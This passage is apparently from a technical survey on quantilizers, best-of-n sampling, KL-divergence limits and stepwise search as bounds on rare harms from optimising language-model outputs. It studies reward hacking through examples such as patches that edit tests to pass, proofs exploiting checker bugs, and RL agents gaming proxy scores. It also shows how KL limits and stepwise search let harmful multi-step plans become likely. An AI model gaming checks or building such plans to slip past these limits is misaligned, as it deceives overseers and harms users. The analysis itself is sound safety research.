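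The cap varies by prompt because the pass rate q does. Half the samples may reach a fixed threshold on an easy question while only one in a million reaches it on a hard one, which makes the cap 2 on the easy question and a million on the hard one. With best-of-n, the cap is n for every prompt, but the quality of the selected output varies. An operator can also fix the cap for threshold search by stopping after N draws and returning nothing if all of them fail. The density ratio of a passing output is then [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]/q, which never exceeds N.

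### Comparison with best-of-n

When q = 1/n, a quantilizer and best-of-n have the same maximum density ratio, n, and use the same number of samples on average. The quantilizer's ratio is n across the whole top 1/n and zero below it, while the ratio for best-of-n rises gradually to n at the very top. Best-of-16 returns something from outside the top sixteenth in about 36% of runs, because that is how often all 16 candidates fall outside it.

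Researchers often summarise the benefit of selection by the win rate, the probability that the searched policy's output scores higher than a fresh sample from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. For threshold search, the fresh sample fails the threshold with probability 1 − q and loses. With probability q it passes, and the two outputs are then equally likely to win, so the win rate is 1 − q/2. For best-of-n, the fresh sample is in effect one more draw alongside the n candidates. If no two outputs tie, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is n/(n + 1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* derives the same result. Beirami and colleagues prove that, in general, the best-of-n win rate is at most n/(n + 1).

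For n = 16, with outputs so varied that the KL formula for best-of-n is practically exact, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Rule | Density-ratio cap | KL (nats) | Win rate | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 16 |
| Quantilizer with the same cap (q = 0.0625) | 16 | 2.77 | 0.969 | 16 |
| Quantilizer with the same KL (q = 0.160) | 6.3 | 1.84 | 0.920 | 6.3 |
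| Quantilizer with the same win rate (q = 0.118) | 8.5 | 2.14 | 0.941 | 8.5 |

The quantilizer wins more often than best-of-n when the cap is fixed, as the optimality theorem implies, but best-of-n wins more often when the KL divergence is fixed. A threshold search needs only (n + 1)/2 draws on average to match best-of-n's win rate, and its cap is also (n + 1)/2, but its KL divergence is higher. The better rule therefore depends on which measure of departure the operator wants to limit.

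Beirami and colleagues focus mainly on KL divergence and conclude that best-of-n offers the better trade-off. In their examples, its win rate at a given KL divergence is nearly the best possible, and threshold search has a lower one. They add that threshold search raises the score more for a given amount of computation. Someone worried about rare harms has reason to compare the two rules at a fixed cap instead, which reverses their ranking. The win rate is calculated from the scorer's own scores, however, so a higher win rate is an improvement only to the extent that those scores are right.

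Best-of-1,000 and a threshold search that accepts one sample in a thousand can each make an output at most 1,000 times as likely, so both raise a one-in-a-million harm to at most one in a thousand. If each occurrence costs $10 million, the expected cost per output rises from $10 to at most $10,000. The two methods differ more when the harm is about as common as the samples the threshold accepts. Suppose one output in a thousand is harmful and all the harmful outputs have the highest scores. The threshold search then always returns a harmful output, while best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

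### Dependence on the base distribution

The theorem compares the searched policy with the base distribution, so it gives no protection if the base distribution is itself harmful. MIRI's announcement suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and acknowledges that a quantilizer's behaviour depends strongly on the choice of base distribution. A language model trained on human writing seems a natural source for such a distribution, although it also learned from careless and malicious people and can produce text that no person wrote.

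A prompt also selects, from everything people might write, only the texts that begin with it. Carey noted in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that we can model a system like GPT-3 as a quantilizer over human text, with q equal to the likelihood that a human would write the given prompt. A prompt with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ permits a density ratio of 10³⁰, so we can infer almost nothing about what follows an unusual prompt from the fact that human text is mostly harmless. An operator can avoid this problem by taking the model's distribution for the actual prompt as the base and measuring its harms there. The cap then covers only the selection that the search adds.

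Even with a good base distribution, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how strongly the search selects. For a threshold search, the probability that an output is harmful is at most the harm's base rate divided by the pass rate. Suppose a model produces a correct proof of a hard theorem once in a million attempts, and a false proof that exploits a bug in the checker once in ten million. About one accepted proof in eleven will then be false. The guarantee is useful only when the base model produces harmful outputs much less often than it succeeds, which is harder to satisfy on difficult tasks because success is rare.

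A single value of q can also be too strict or too lenient for the task. Suppose 95% of a model's patches are partial fixes that score 0.5, 4.9% are full fixes that score 0.9, and 0.1% edit the tests and score 1.0.

| q | Partial fix | Full fix | Edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At q = 0.5 the outputs are mostly mediocre, and at q = 0.001 they are all harmful. A q of 0.05 works well, but an operator who can see only the scores doesn't know where the good range of q lies. There may be no good range. If every high-scoring output is harmful, any strong selection does badly, and the only remedy is a better way to score outputs.

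An alternative is to sample from all outputs that score within some margin of the maximum. This rule returns fewer mediocre outputs, but it is more likely to keep only high-cost ones. In this example, a margin of 5% would leave only edited tests. The rule also has no fixed density-ratio cap, because outputs that close to the maximum may be very rare under the base model.

### When imitation or full optimisation does better

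The cost theorem assumes that whatever the score omits can only make an output worse. Carey drops that assumption and splits true utility into the score and a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. He assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over the base distribution. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention something in the instructions but will still show it properly in the demonstrations. He then asks which policy gives the best guaranteed utility. In the table, c is a non-negative limit on the hidden part, and imitation means sampling from the base distribution without selection.

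| Possible values of the hidden part | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | A quantilizer | E[s] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| At least −c | Full optimisation or imitation, whichever gives more | max s − c, or E₀[s] − k |
| No limit either way | Imitation | E₀[s] − k |

The top row, with c = 0, is Taylor's original setting. Allowing even a modest hidden benefit weakens the guarantee a great deal. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, the expected hidden loss is at most 10 if c = 0, but it can reach 55 if c = 5. In that worst case, the quantilizer returns only the tenth of outputs that have a hidden loss of 55, and the other nine tenths each have a hidden benefit of 5, so the base average is still −1.

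If hidden losses can't exceed c but hidden benefits have no limit, a quantilizer (with q below 1) lacks the advantages of both full optimisation and imitation. Every output it returns can have the full loss of c, while a large benefit among the low-scoring outputs it discards keeps the base average acceptable. Full optimisation also risks at most c, but it can get the highest score. Imitation keeps the low-scoring outputs and their hidden benefits, so its average stays acceptable.

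If hidden losses and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from the base distribution can be arbitrarily bad. The departure must make at least one output more common and another less common. An adversary can give the more common output an enormous hidden loss and the less common one an enormous hidden benefit, so that the two cancel in expectation under the base distribution but produce a large expected loss after selection.

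MIRI mentions a related weakness that Taylor identified: quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Suppose half of all outputs have side effects worth +1,000, the other half have side effects worth −1,002, and the score reflects neither. The average side effect is −1, which looks harmless. But if the top tenth by score happens to contain only outputs from the bad half, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average side effect of −1,002. The cost theorem still holds. Harms average 501 under the base model, so the limit is 5,010, which is too high to be useful. An operator of a language model should therefore apply the theorem to harms alone, without subtracting benefits.

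### Experiments on quantilizing demonstrations

Carey tested quantilization on three modified control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. In each task, the learning program received a proxy score that differed from the true score.

| Task | Proxy score | True performance | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | How far right the car is at each step | Minus 1 per step until the finish | 901 |
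| Hopper (make a simulated robot hop) | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball (an Atari game) | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey played the Mountain Car games himself, split the Hopper games with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from a public dataset of human play. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy them. He tested values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs for each value, and compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning program that maximised the proxy.

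The reinforcement learning programs exploited the proxy in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball so that it bounced indefinitely. All three scored high on the proxy but had low true performance, and the quantilizers did better than all of them.

Quantilizers compare less favourably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

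The results also don't follow the theory closely. The cost theorem applies only to Video Pinball, because the hidden part of its true score is a pure penalty. It doesn't apply to the other two tasks, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey names two sources of error that the theorem ignores. The program has only a sample of demonstrations, and the trained network only approximates the distribution it should copy. The sample can be very small, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 for Hopper. Threshold search on a language model avoids both problems, because it can draw as many samples as it needs from the base distribution and it returns one of them unchanged.

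## What a KL limit does and does not guarantee

The guarantees for quantilizers and best-of-n both depend on a cap on the density ratio. Papers on language models more often report a KL divergence, and many training methods limit only that. On its own, a limit on the KL divergence between a searched policy and the base model bounds how far the average score can rise, as long as the base model rarely produces extreme scores. It gives very little protection against rare harms.

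### The policy with the highest score for a given KL

Among all policies within a given KL divergence of the base model, the one with the highest average score is the exponentially tilted policy:

p_β(y) = p₀(y) · exp(βs(y)) / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(βs)]

The parameter β sets the strength of selection. When β is zero, the policy is the base model, and as β grows, probability moves towards high-scoring outputs. This policy is the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a standard way to train language models on human preferences.

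To see why it is optimal, take any policy p and measure its KL divergence from the tilted policy. Substituting the definition of p_β gives

KL(p‖p_β) = KL(p‖p₀) − β·E[s] + ln Z,

where E[s] is the average score under p. The left-hand side is never negative, so

β·E[s] ≤ KL(p‖p₀) + ln Z,

with equality only when p is the tilted policy itself. A policy with no more KL divergence than p_β therefore can't have a higher average score. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove this and add a useful consequence. If a policy keeps to the same KL limit and its average score is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most βε.

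In the example of the three patches, the search had a KL divergence of 0.348 nats and an average score of 0.670. The tilted policy with the same KL divergence has an average score of 0.673, so the search was almost optimal. But it returned patch C, which edits the tests, 10% of the time, while the tilted policy returns it 6.2% of the time. You can't see this difference from the KL divergence or the average score.

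### The square-root bound on score gains

Mroueh turns the same inequality into a limit on how much any policy can gain. Subtracting the base model's average score from both sides gives

β·(E[s] − E₀[s]) ≤ KL + ln E₀[exp(β(s − E₀[s]))]

The last term depends on how often the base model produces extreme scores. Scores are sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if this term is at most β²σ²/2 for every β, positive or negative. Roughly, their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Dividing by β then gives

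E[s] − E₀[s] ≤ KL/β + βσ²/2

This holds for every positive β, and the right-hand side is smallest at β = √(2·KL)/σ. With that choice,

E[s] − E₀[s] ≤ √(2σ²·KL)

If the base model's scores follow a normal distribution, the tilted policy reaches this limit exactly, raising the average score by βσ² at a KL divergence of β²σ²/2. Best-of-n comes close to the limit. With n = 1,000, its KL divergence is 5.91 nats, for which the bound allows an average gain of 3.44 standard deviations, and best-of-n gains 3.24 on average.

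When scores lie in a fixed range, the variance factor σ² is at most a quarter of the squared range. The patches score between 0.5 and 1.0, so σ is at most 0.25, and a KL divergence of 0.348 nats can raise the average score by at most 0.209. The actual gain was 0.129.

Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm can't exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on the base model's scores and the KL divergence. Doubling the maximum gain takes four times the KL divergence. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence grows like ln n, that means raising n to roughly its fourth power. The limit is higher if the base model produces extreme scores more often. For sub-gamma scores, whose tails lie between those of a normal and an exponential distribution, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence.

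The proof does not require s to be the score, so the bound also applies to true utility, the scorer's error or a cost. It limits decreases as well as increases. The main guarantee of a KL limit is that if the error is sub-Gaussian under the base model, the average error after search stays within √(2σ²·KL) of its value before. Kwa and colleagues show that a KL limit does not give this protection when errors are heavy-tailed.

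The variance factor can be much larger than the ordinary variance. For a harm that occurs once in a million outputs, let s be 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The variance of s is about one in a million, but the smallest valid variance factor is about 0.036. At a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, the square-root bound allows the harm's probability to rise to 0.65.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best possible trade

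Researchers often compare selection methods by the win rate they achieve at a given KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n falls short of its maximum win rate, n/(n + 1), by at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two draws from the base model are identical. The shortfall is negligible for long, varied texts.

The win rate of a policy is simply the average quantile of its outputs in the base model's ranking. The policy with the best win rate for a given KL divergence is therefore a tilted policy that uses the quantile u in place of the score, with a density ratio proportional to exp(cu) for some constant c. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch derive its win rate and KL divergence for continuous scores and compare it with best-of-n. Their formulas give these values:

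| n | KL (nats) | Win rate, best-of-n | Best possible win rate | Cap, best-of-n | Cap, optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 | 16 | 17.0 |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is just under one percentage point, and almost vanishes by n = 16. Best-of-n gets this result without computing probabilities or tuning a penalty.

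Two policies with the same KL divergence from the base model and nearly the same win rate can still behave differently. One of Beirami and colleagues' examples has three outputs with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.717, compared with 0.724 for the optimal policy with the same KL divergence. But best-of-4 returns the worst output in 0.8% of runs, while the optimal policy does so in 4.1%.

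Win rates don't measure the size of score differences. For average scores, Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as texts get longer. They assume that a model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution and that the score is a sum over tokens. With exp(mδ) candidates, and so a KL limit of δ nats per token, the KL divergence per token between the two policies tends to zero as m grows.

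The theorem's conditions are far from ordinary use. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer would need e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, candidates. The total divergence can also keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the text. Yang and colleagues' numerical tests are more relevant to practice. With random probabilities and scores over more than 1,000 outputs, the KL divergence between the two policies stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it could be larger but stayed below 0.5 nats.

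Real models choose each token based on the earlier ones. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the score is a sum of local terms. They also show that, for continuous scores, the two policies coincide without taking a limit if and only if the scores have a maximum and each output's shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. The tilt then multiplies the probability density of an output at quantile u by a constant times uⁿ⁻¹, which is the best-of-n density ratio. For d equally likely outputs with scores of this form, the remaining divergence between the policies shrinks like 1/d². At n = 10 and d = 1,000, it is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

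Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when scores are bounded, but it doesn't show that the policies converge. The bound is at least 1.3 nats when the KL limit is 1 nat, and it increases as the limit rises.

### How far a rare harm can rise

To find what a KL limit implies for a particular harm, sort all outputs into harmful and harmless. Let a be the harm's base rate and b its probability after search. Each policy is now a coin flip, and by the data processing inequality the divergence between the two flips can't exceed the divergence between the full distributions:

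b · ln(b/a) + (1 − b) · ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)] ≤ KL

Any b that satisfies this inequality is possible. A policy can reach it by drawing from the base model's harmful outputs with probability b and from its harmless outputs otherwise. The KL divergence of this policy from the base model is exactly the left-hand side of the inequality.

With a base rate of one in a million and a KL divergence of 5.91 nats (the KL formula's value for best-of-1,000), b can be as large as 0.478. An operator who knew only the KL divergence therefore could not rule out harmful outputs in nearly half of all runs. The cap of 1,000 limits them to one run in a thousand. At the earlier cost of $10 million per occurrence, the expected cost per output could reach about $4.8 million under the KL limit, compared with $10,000 under the cap.

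The KL limit is so permissive because it charges for the logarithm of the density ratio. Making a one-in-a-million harm certain costs only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and making it happen half the time costs a little less than half of that. In general,

b ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/a)

Even an extremely low base rate gives little protection under a KL limit, because the bound depends on the base rate only through a logarithm. Russo (2026) proves the general result for a single rare action in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. If the action's base rate is a, its probability can rise to the order of 1/ln(1/a) under a fixed KL limit, but only to the order of √a under a fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence.

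The table compares the three kinds of limit, using the values for best-of-1,000: a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 499 and a cap of 1,000.

| Base rate | Highest rate under the KL limit | Highest rate under the chi-squared limit | Highest rate under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.48 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.32 | 0.0007 | 0.000001 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.23 | 0.00002 | 0.000000001 |

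When a harm's base rate falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the cap's upper bound on its probability falls by a factor of a million, while the KL bound falls by about half. The cap gives a weaker guarantee only when the harm is already fairly common. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the cap allows a probability of 1 and the KL limit allows 0.90, which is hardly better.

Tightening the KL limit helps, but the limit has to be very small to keep rare harms rare. At 0.1 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can still rise to about 0.012, or 12,000 times its base rate. To guarantee a rate of at most one in a thousand for that harm from the KL divergence alone, an operator would need a limit of about 0.006 nats, far below the 0.19 nats of best-of-2 sampling.

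### Why the cap, not the KL, makes best-of-n safe

Best-of-1,000 and the policy that returns a harmful output 48% of the time have the same KL divergence of 5.91 nats. Best-of-1,000 spreads this divergence over the whole ranking by making each good output somewhat more likely, but never more than 1,000 times as likely. Nearly all of the harmful policy's divergence comes from one kind of output, which it makes 478,000 times as likely. Rare harms therefore stay improbable under best-of-n because it caps how much more likely any output can become, and a report that gives only the KL divergence omits this cap.

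The tilted policy shows that a method in common use can lack this protection. We can write its density ratio in terms of its KL divergence and its own average score s̄:

p_β(y)/p₀(y) = exp[KL + β(s(y) − s̄)]

This policy is exp(KL) times as likely as the base model to produce a given output whose score equals the policy's average. For higher-scoring outputs, this ratio grows exponentially with the score, so it has no upper limit if scores have none, however small the KL divergence is.

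Suppose the base model's scores follow a normal distribution, and every output scoring more than six standard deviations above the mean is harmful and exploits a flaw in the scorer. The base model produces such an output about once in a billion draws, and best-of-1,000 returns one at most once in a million runs. A tilted policy with the same KL divergence from the base model, 5.91 nats, shifts the whole distribution up by 3.44 standard deviations. The harmful outputs then start only 2.56 standard deviations above the new mean, and the policy returns one about once in 190 runs.

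This contrast also disproves a conjecture by Yang and colleagues. They showed that best-of-n and the tilted policy agree on typical outputs, and conjectured that the probability of an unusual average score also falls at the same exponential rate under both as texts get longer. With n = exp(KL) candidates, best-of-n can make an output at most exp(KL) times as likely as under the base model, but the tilted policy exceeds that factor for every output that scores above the policy's own average. For unusually high scores, the excess grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the rates differ. The near-optimality results cover averages and typical outputs, so an operator can't infer from them that a policy trained with a KL penalty is as safe as best-of-n.

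If no score exceeds s_max, a tilted policy's density ratio is at most exp[β(s_max − E₀[s])], although this cap can be very large. Tilting by quantile works better because a quantile can't exceed 1. The win-rate-optimal policy tilts by quantile, and for n = 16 its cap is 17, close to that of best-of-n. If the policy instead tilts by the score itself and scores are normally distributed, the density ratio has no cap, even at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats.

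### Averages, estimates and unprecedented events

A KL limit on a real system is usually weaker than a limit on each prompt, because the standard formulation, which Mroueh also uses, limits only the average over prompts. If the average is 5.91 nats and one prompt in a hundred accounts for all of it, that prompt can have a divergence of 591 nats. The system could then always answer that prompt with a text that the base model would produce with a probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁷. The cap for best-of-n, however, applies to every prompt separately.

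Developers of a trained policy also have to use samples to estimate its KL divergence from the base model. Gui and colleagues warn that this estimate can be poor and that a policy trained with a penalty on it may learn to exploit its errors. In their experiments, response lengths varied widely in ways the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its bounds can be calculated from n.

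A KL limit gives one absolute guarantee. If an outcome has zero probability under the base model, any policy with a finite KL divergence from that model also gives it zero probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) counts this as an advantage over limiting total variation, which lets a policy move some probability to outcomes the base model would never produce. But the guarantee rules out almost nothing for a language model, because the model gives nearly every outcome a nonzero probability.

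The same paper describes a situation in which an agent can behave badly with only a small KL divergence from the base model. The base model imitates people by Bayesian inference, weighing many hypotheses about how they act. When something unprecedented but simple to describe happens, an agent under a KL limit can switch to a simple policy that maximises its reward. More training data makes the remaining unprecedented events more complex, but the safe KL limit rises extremely slowly. A developer therefore can't assume that a better imitator of this kind justifies a much looser KL limit.

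## How selection at every step compounds with depth

The bounds so far apply to a search that selects once, among finished outputs. Many systems instead select repeatedly during generation, each time extending the text they selected at the previous step. The KL divergence bounds then add across steps, and the density-ratio bounds multiply.

### Search as repeated selection

Blockwise best-of-n is the simplest method of this kind. It draws n candidates for the first block of B tokens from the base model, keeps the highest-scoring one, draws n continuations of it, and repeats this until the text ends. Beirami and colleagues credit the method to Mudgal and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024 as part of a technique called controlled decoding. The scorer has to rate unfinished text, and Mudgal and colleagues argued that its score should be a value estimate. When one block is long enough for the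 whole answer, the method is ordinary best-of-n.

Beam search keeps several partial texts instead of one. At each step it extends each with a few candidate blocks, scores the results and keeps the best few. Value-guided tree search can also return to a partial text it set aside earlier. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, repeatedly starts at the prompt, follows the tree to a promising partial text, adds continuations, and uses their scores to revise the scores of the partial texts that led to them.

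In all these methods, the density ratio of a finished text is the product of the ratios of its blocks. If y consists of blocks y₁ to y_T,

p(y)/p₀(y) = Π p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p₀(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

*W2S-AlignTree* (2025), which applies Monte Carlo tree search to language models, takes the logarithm of this product to split a whole answer's score into a score for each token. Both bounds on repeated selection follow from the same identity.

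### KL limits add and caps multiply

Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the searched policy's outputs gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(p‖p₀) = E[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T]

Here KLₜ is the divergence between the winning block and an ordinary block from the base model, given the text so far. Choosing one block is ordinary best-of-n with the text so far as the prompt, so KLₜ is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n whatever that text is. The sum has one term for each block, and therefore

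KL(p‖p₀) ≤ E[number of blocks] · [ln n − (n − 1)/n]

This is Beirami and colleagues' theorem for blockwise best-of-n. It holds however partial texts are scored, even if the scores are poor estimates of value. The expected number of blocks is an average over the searched policy's outputs, so a scorer that favours long answers raises the bound. Beirami and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence by multiplying the number of blocks in each output by the single-selection formula. On average, this estimate is at least as large as the true divergence.

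The limit can be loose when blocks are very short, because the candidates are often identical. Suppose a block is one token, and the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. Best-of-16 then produces a KL divergence from the base model of at most 0.27 nats at that position, while the formula's limit is 1.84 nats.

Each selection makes a block at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. These factors multiply across steps, so T selections make a text at most nᵀ times as likely.

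| Search | KL limit (nats) | Density-ratio cap |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on whole texts | 1.84 | 16 |
| Best-of-2 on each of 10 blocks | 1.93 | 1,024 |
| Best-of-16 on each of 2 blocks | 3.67 | 256 |
| Best-of-16 on each of 10 blocks | 18.4 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Best-of-16 on each of 100 blocks | 184 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |

The four best-of-16 searches differ only in how often they select. Each produces 16 candidates for every stretch of text, so they generate the same number of tokens for texts of equal length. Neither limit for ten blocks of best-of-16 gives much protection against a one-in-a-million harm. Making such a harm certain takes a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, less than the 18.4 the theorem allows, and the cap would permit a probability far above 1.

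The first two rows have nearly the same KL limit, but the cap is 64 times as high when the search selects at every block. An operator who compared the two designs by KL divergence alone would judge them about equally conservative.

Beirami and colleagues' intuition for this growth is that repeated selection in effect compares exponentially many complete texts. This also makes repeated selection useful in practice. They report that blockwise best-of-n generally achieves trade-offs between reward and KL divergence similar to those of best-of-n on complete texts, with an n ten times smaller.

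### A ten-step plan

The exponential growth can be real and not just the result of a loose upper bound. Suppose a plan has ten steps and needs a particular option at each one. If the base model picks that option with probability 1/4 whenever the earlier steps are in place, it produces the whole plan with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose also that the scorer ranks that option highest at every step.

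Stepwise best-of-16 misses the option at a given step only if all 16 candidates lack it, which has probability (3/4)¹⁶, or about 1%. It therefore completes the plan with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Best-of-16 on whole plans generates the same number of tokens but completes the plan at most 16 times in a million, regardless of the scorer. It would need about 2.5 million whole plans, instead of 16, to reach 90%.

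The plan becomes about 950,000 times as likely, still far below the cap of 1.1 × 10¹². The increase nearly reaches the cap when every step needs a rare option, as in other versions of the plan.

| Base probability of each step | Base rate of the plan | Rate under stepwise best-of-16 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.90 | 9.5 × 10⁵ |
| 1/16 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.012 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
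| 1/1,000 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹² |

In the last row, the search multiplies the plan's probability by almost the full cap, but the plan remains too rare to matter. The first row has the smallest ratio but the largest practical effect. If each step of a plan is common enough to appear among n candidates, stepwise search makes the plan likely, and its length hardly matters. An operator can't rule out such a plan just because the base model almost never produces it from start to finish.

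### Why the number of nodes is not a cap

The number of partial texts that the search examines cannot replace nᵀ as the cap. The stepwise search in the example examines only 160 nodes (16 at each of ten steps). If its cap were 160, as it would be for best-of-160 on whole plans, it could produce the plan at a rate of at most 160 times the base rate, which is 0.00015. The actual rate is 0.90.

The proof for best-of-n doesn't cover selection at every step, because it assumes that every candidate follows the base model's distribution for the original prompt. This holds when whole texts are sampled from the prompt, but candidates for the tenth step continue a text that nine rounds of selection have already shaped.

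A valid argument counts the texts the search could have reached. Suppose we draw n continuations at every node to build a complete tree before the search starts. The tree has nᵀ complete texts, and each of them, taken alone, is an ordinary sample from the base model. Blockwise best-of-n explores a small part of this tree and returns one of its texts, so the probability of returning y is at most nᵀ · p₀(y).

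The same argument covers beam search. Suppose a search draws 16 first blocks, keeps the best four, and at each later step draws four continuations of each text it kept. Like blockwise best-of-16, it examines 16 candidates at each of ten steps, but its cap is 16 × 4⁹, or about 4.2 million, because the cap depends on how many continuations each text receives. These caps assume that the search samples its candidates. Classical beam search deterministically extends the most likely texts, so it always returns the same text y, whose density ratio is 1/p₀(y).

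An adaptive search chooses where to draw next as it goes, so it may draw many times at one node and once at another. In the ten-step example, a search that draws at each step until the preferred option appears needs an average of four draws per step, or about 40 in total. It always completes the plan, which makes the plan a million times as likely.

There is a valid cap for such searches, but it is enormous. Suppose the search makes at most N draws in total, each of them one block. If y is somewhere in its tree, then some T of the N draws produced the blocks of y in order. For any particular choice of T draws, the probability of this is at most p₀(y), even if the search used everything it had seen to decide where to draw. Adding up over all the choices gives

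p(y) ≤ N! / [T! (N − T)!] · p₀(y)

With N = 160 and T = 10, the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁵. It exceeds 16¹⁰ because an adaptive search can divide its 160 draws among the steps in any way.

### Harm in one step and harm in a whole plan

Some harms happen in a single step, such as a command that deletes a user's files. For these, repeated selection is much less dangerous than the factor nᵀ suggests. Suppose that in every state the search can reach, the base model's next step is harmful with probability at most a. Best-of-n raises this to at most n · a at each step, and the probability that at least one of T steps is harmful is at most the sum:

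P(harm) ≤ T · n · a

With ten steps, n = 16 and a at one in a million, the limit is 0.00016. For this kind of harm, best-of-16 on whole texts has the same limit, because the base model's chance of a harmful step somewhere in the text can be as high as T · a, and the cap multiplies that by n. By the same argument, if the base model's expected cost per step is at most k in every reachable state, the search's expected total cost is at most T · n · k.

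The limit on a has to hold in every reachable state, including contexts that the search creates. A low average over the base model's own texts isn't enough. Suppose a harmful step is certain after one sequence of nine steps, each with a base probability of 1/4, and impossible otherwise. The base model reaches the harmful step about four times in a million. If the scorer ranks each of those nine steps highest, stepwise best-of-16 reaches it in 91% of runs.

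Other harms arise only from several steps together. Ten edits to a program may each look ordinary but together open a security hole. Because no single step is harmful, the only limit that applies is the one on the whole plan, whose probability under search is at most nᵀ times its base rate. The ten-step example shows that search can raise the probability enough within this limit to make the plan almost certain. This requires a scorer that favours each edit, which could happen if a value estimate has learned that such edits tend to precede high final scores.

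### Quantilizing over many steps

Vanessa Kosoy makes this distinction precise in her multi-step version of quantilization. Taylor had considered a series of independent games, with the score and the hidden cost each summed over the games. A quantilizer that uses the same fraction q in every game raises each game's expected cost by a factor of at most 1/q, so the expected total rises by at most the same factor. The bound doesn't grow to 1/qᵀ over T games because Taylor assumes that no cost depends on a combination of games.

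Kosoy allows actions to affect what comes later. She works with a finite Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. The score and the hidden cost are still sums, now over the states that the agent visits, with weights that may discount later times. Let Z(x) be the weighted share of time that a policy spends in state x, and Z₀(x) the same share for a base policy. If the hidden cost averages at most k under the base policy, the guaranteed value of the new policy is

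E[s] − k · max Z(x)/Z₀(x),

where E[s] is its average score and the maximum is over all states. In the worst case, an adversary puts the entire cost on the state whose share has risen by the largest factor. This has the same form as the guarantee for a one-shot quantilizer, E[s] − k/q, with a ratio of visits in place of the ratio for a complete history.

The policy with the best guarantee needs to depend only on the current state and the time, or only on the state if the discount is geometric (the weight falls by a constant factor per step). Kosoy gives an algorithm that finds this policy in polynomial time, so planning with the guarantee isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, this one generally has to randomize its choices. No simple recipe like sampling from the top fraction produces it, because a policy can't set the shares of the different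 states independently.

How much protection this gives a language model depends on what counts as a state. If a state in the ten-step example records only whether the current step uses the preferred option, the option's share rises from 0.25 to 0.99, a factor of about 4. If a state records the whole text so far, the state in which all ten steps use the preferred option becomes about 950,000 times as common. The whole text is the natural state because the base model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones. But then assuming that costs add up over states doesn't rule out any cost, since the last state contains the entire plan and a cost can attach to it. The factor of 4 applies only when the harm is a sum of harms from separate steps.

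### What an exact value estimate would achieve

Theories of stepwise search mostly study scorers that estimate value, and they ask how closely a search can approach an ideal distribution. Let s(y) be a non-negative final score. The ideal policy makes each text more or less likely in proportion to that score:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · s(y) / E₀[s]

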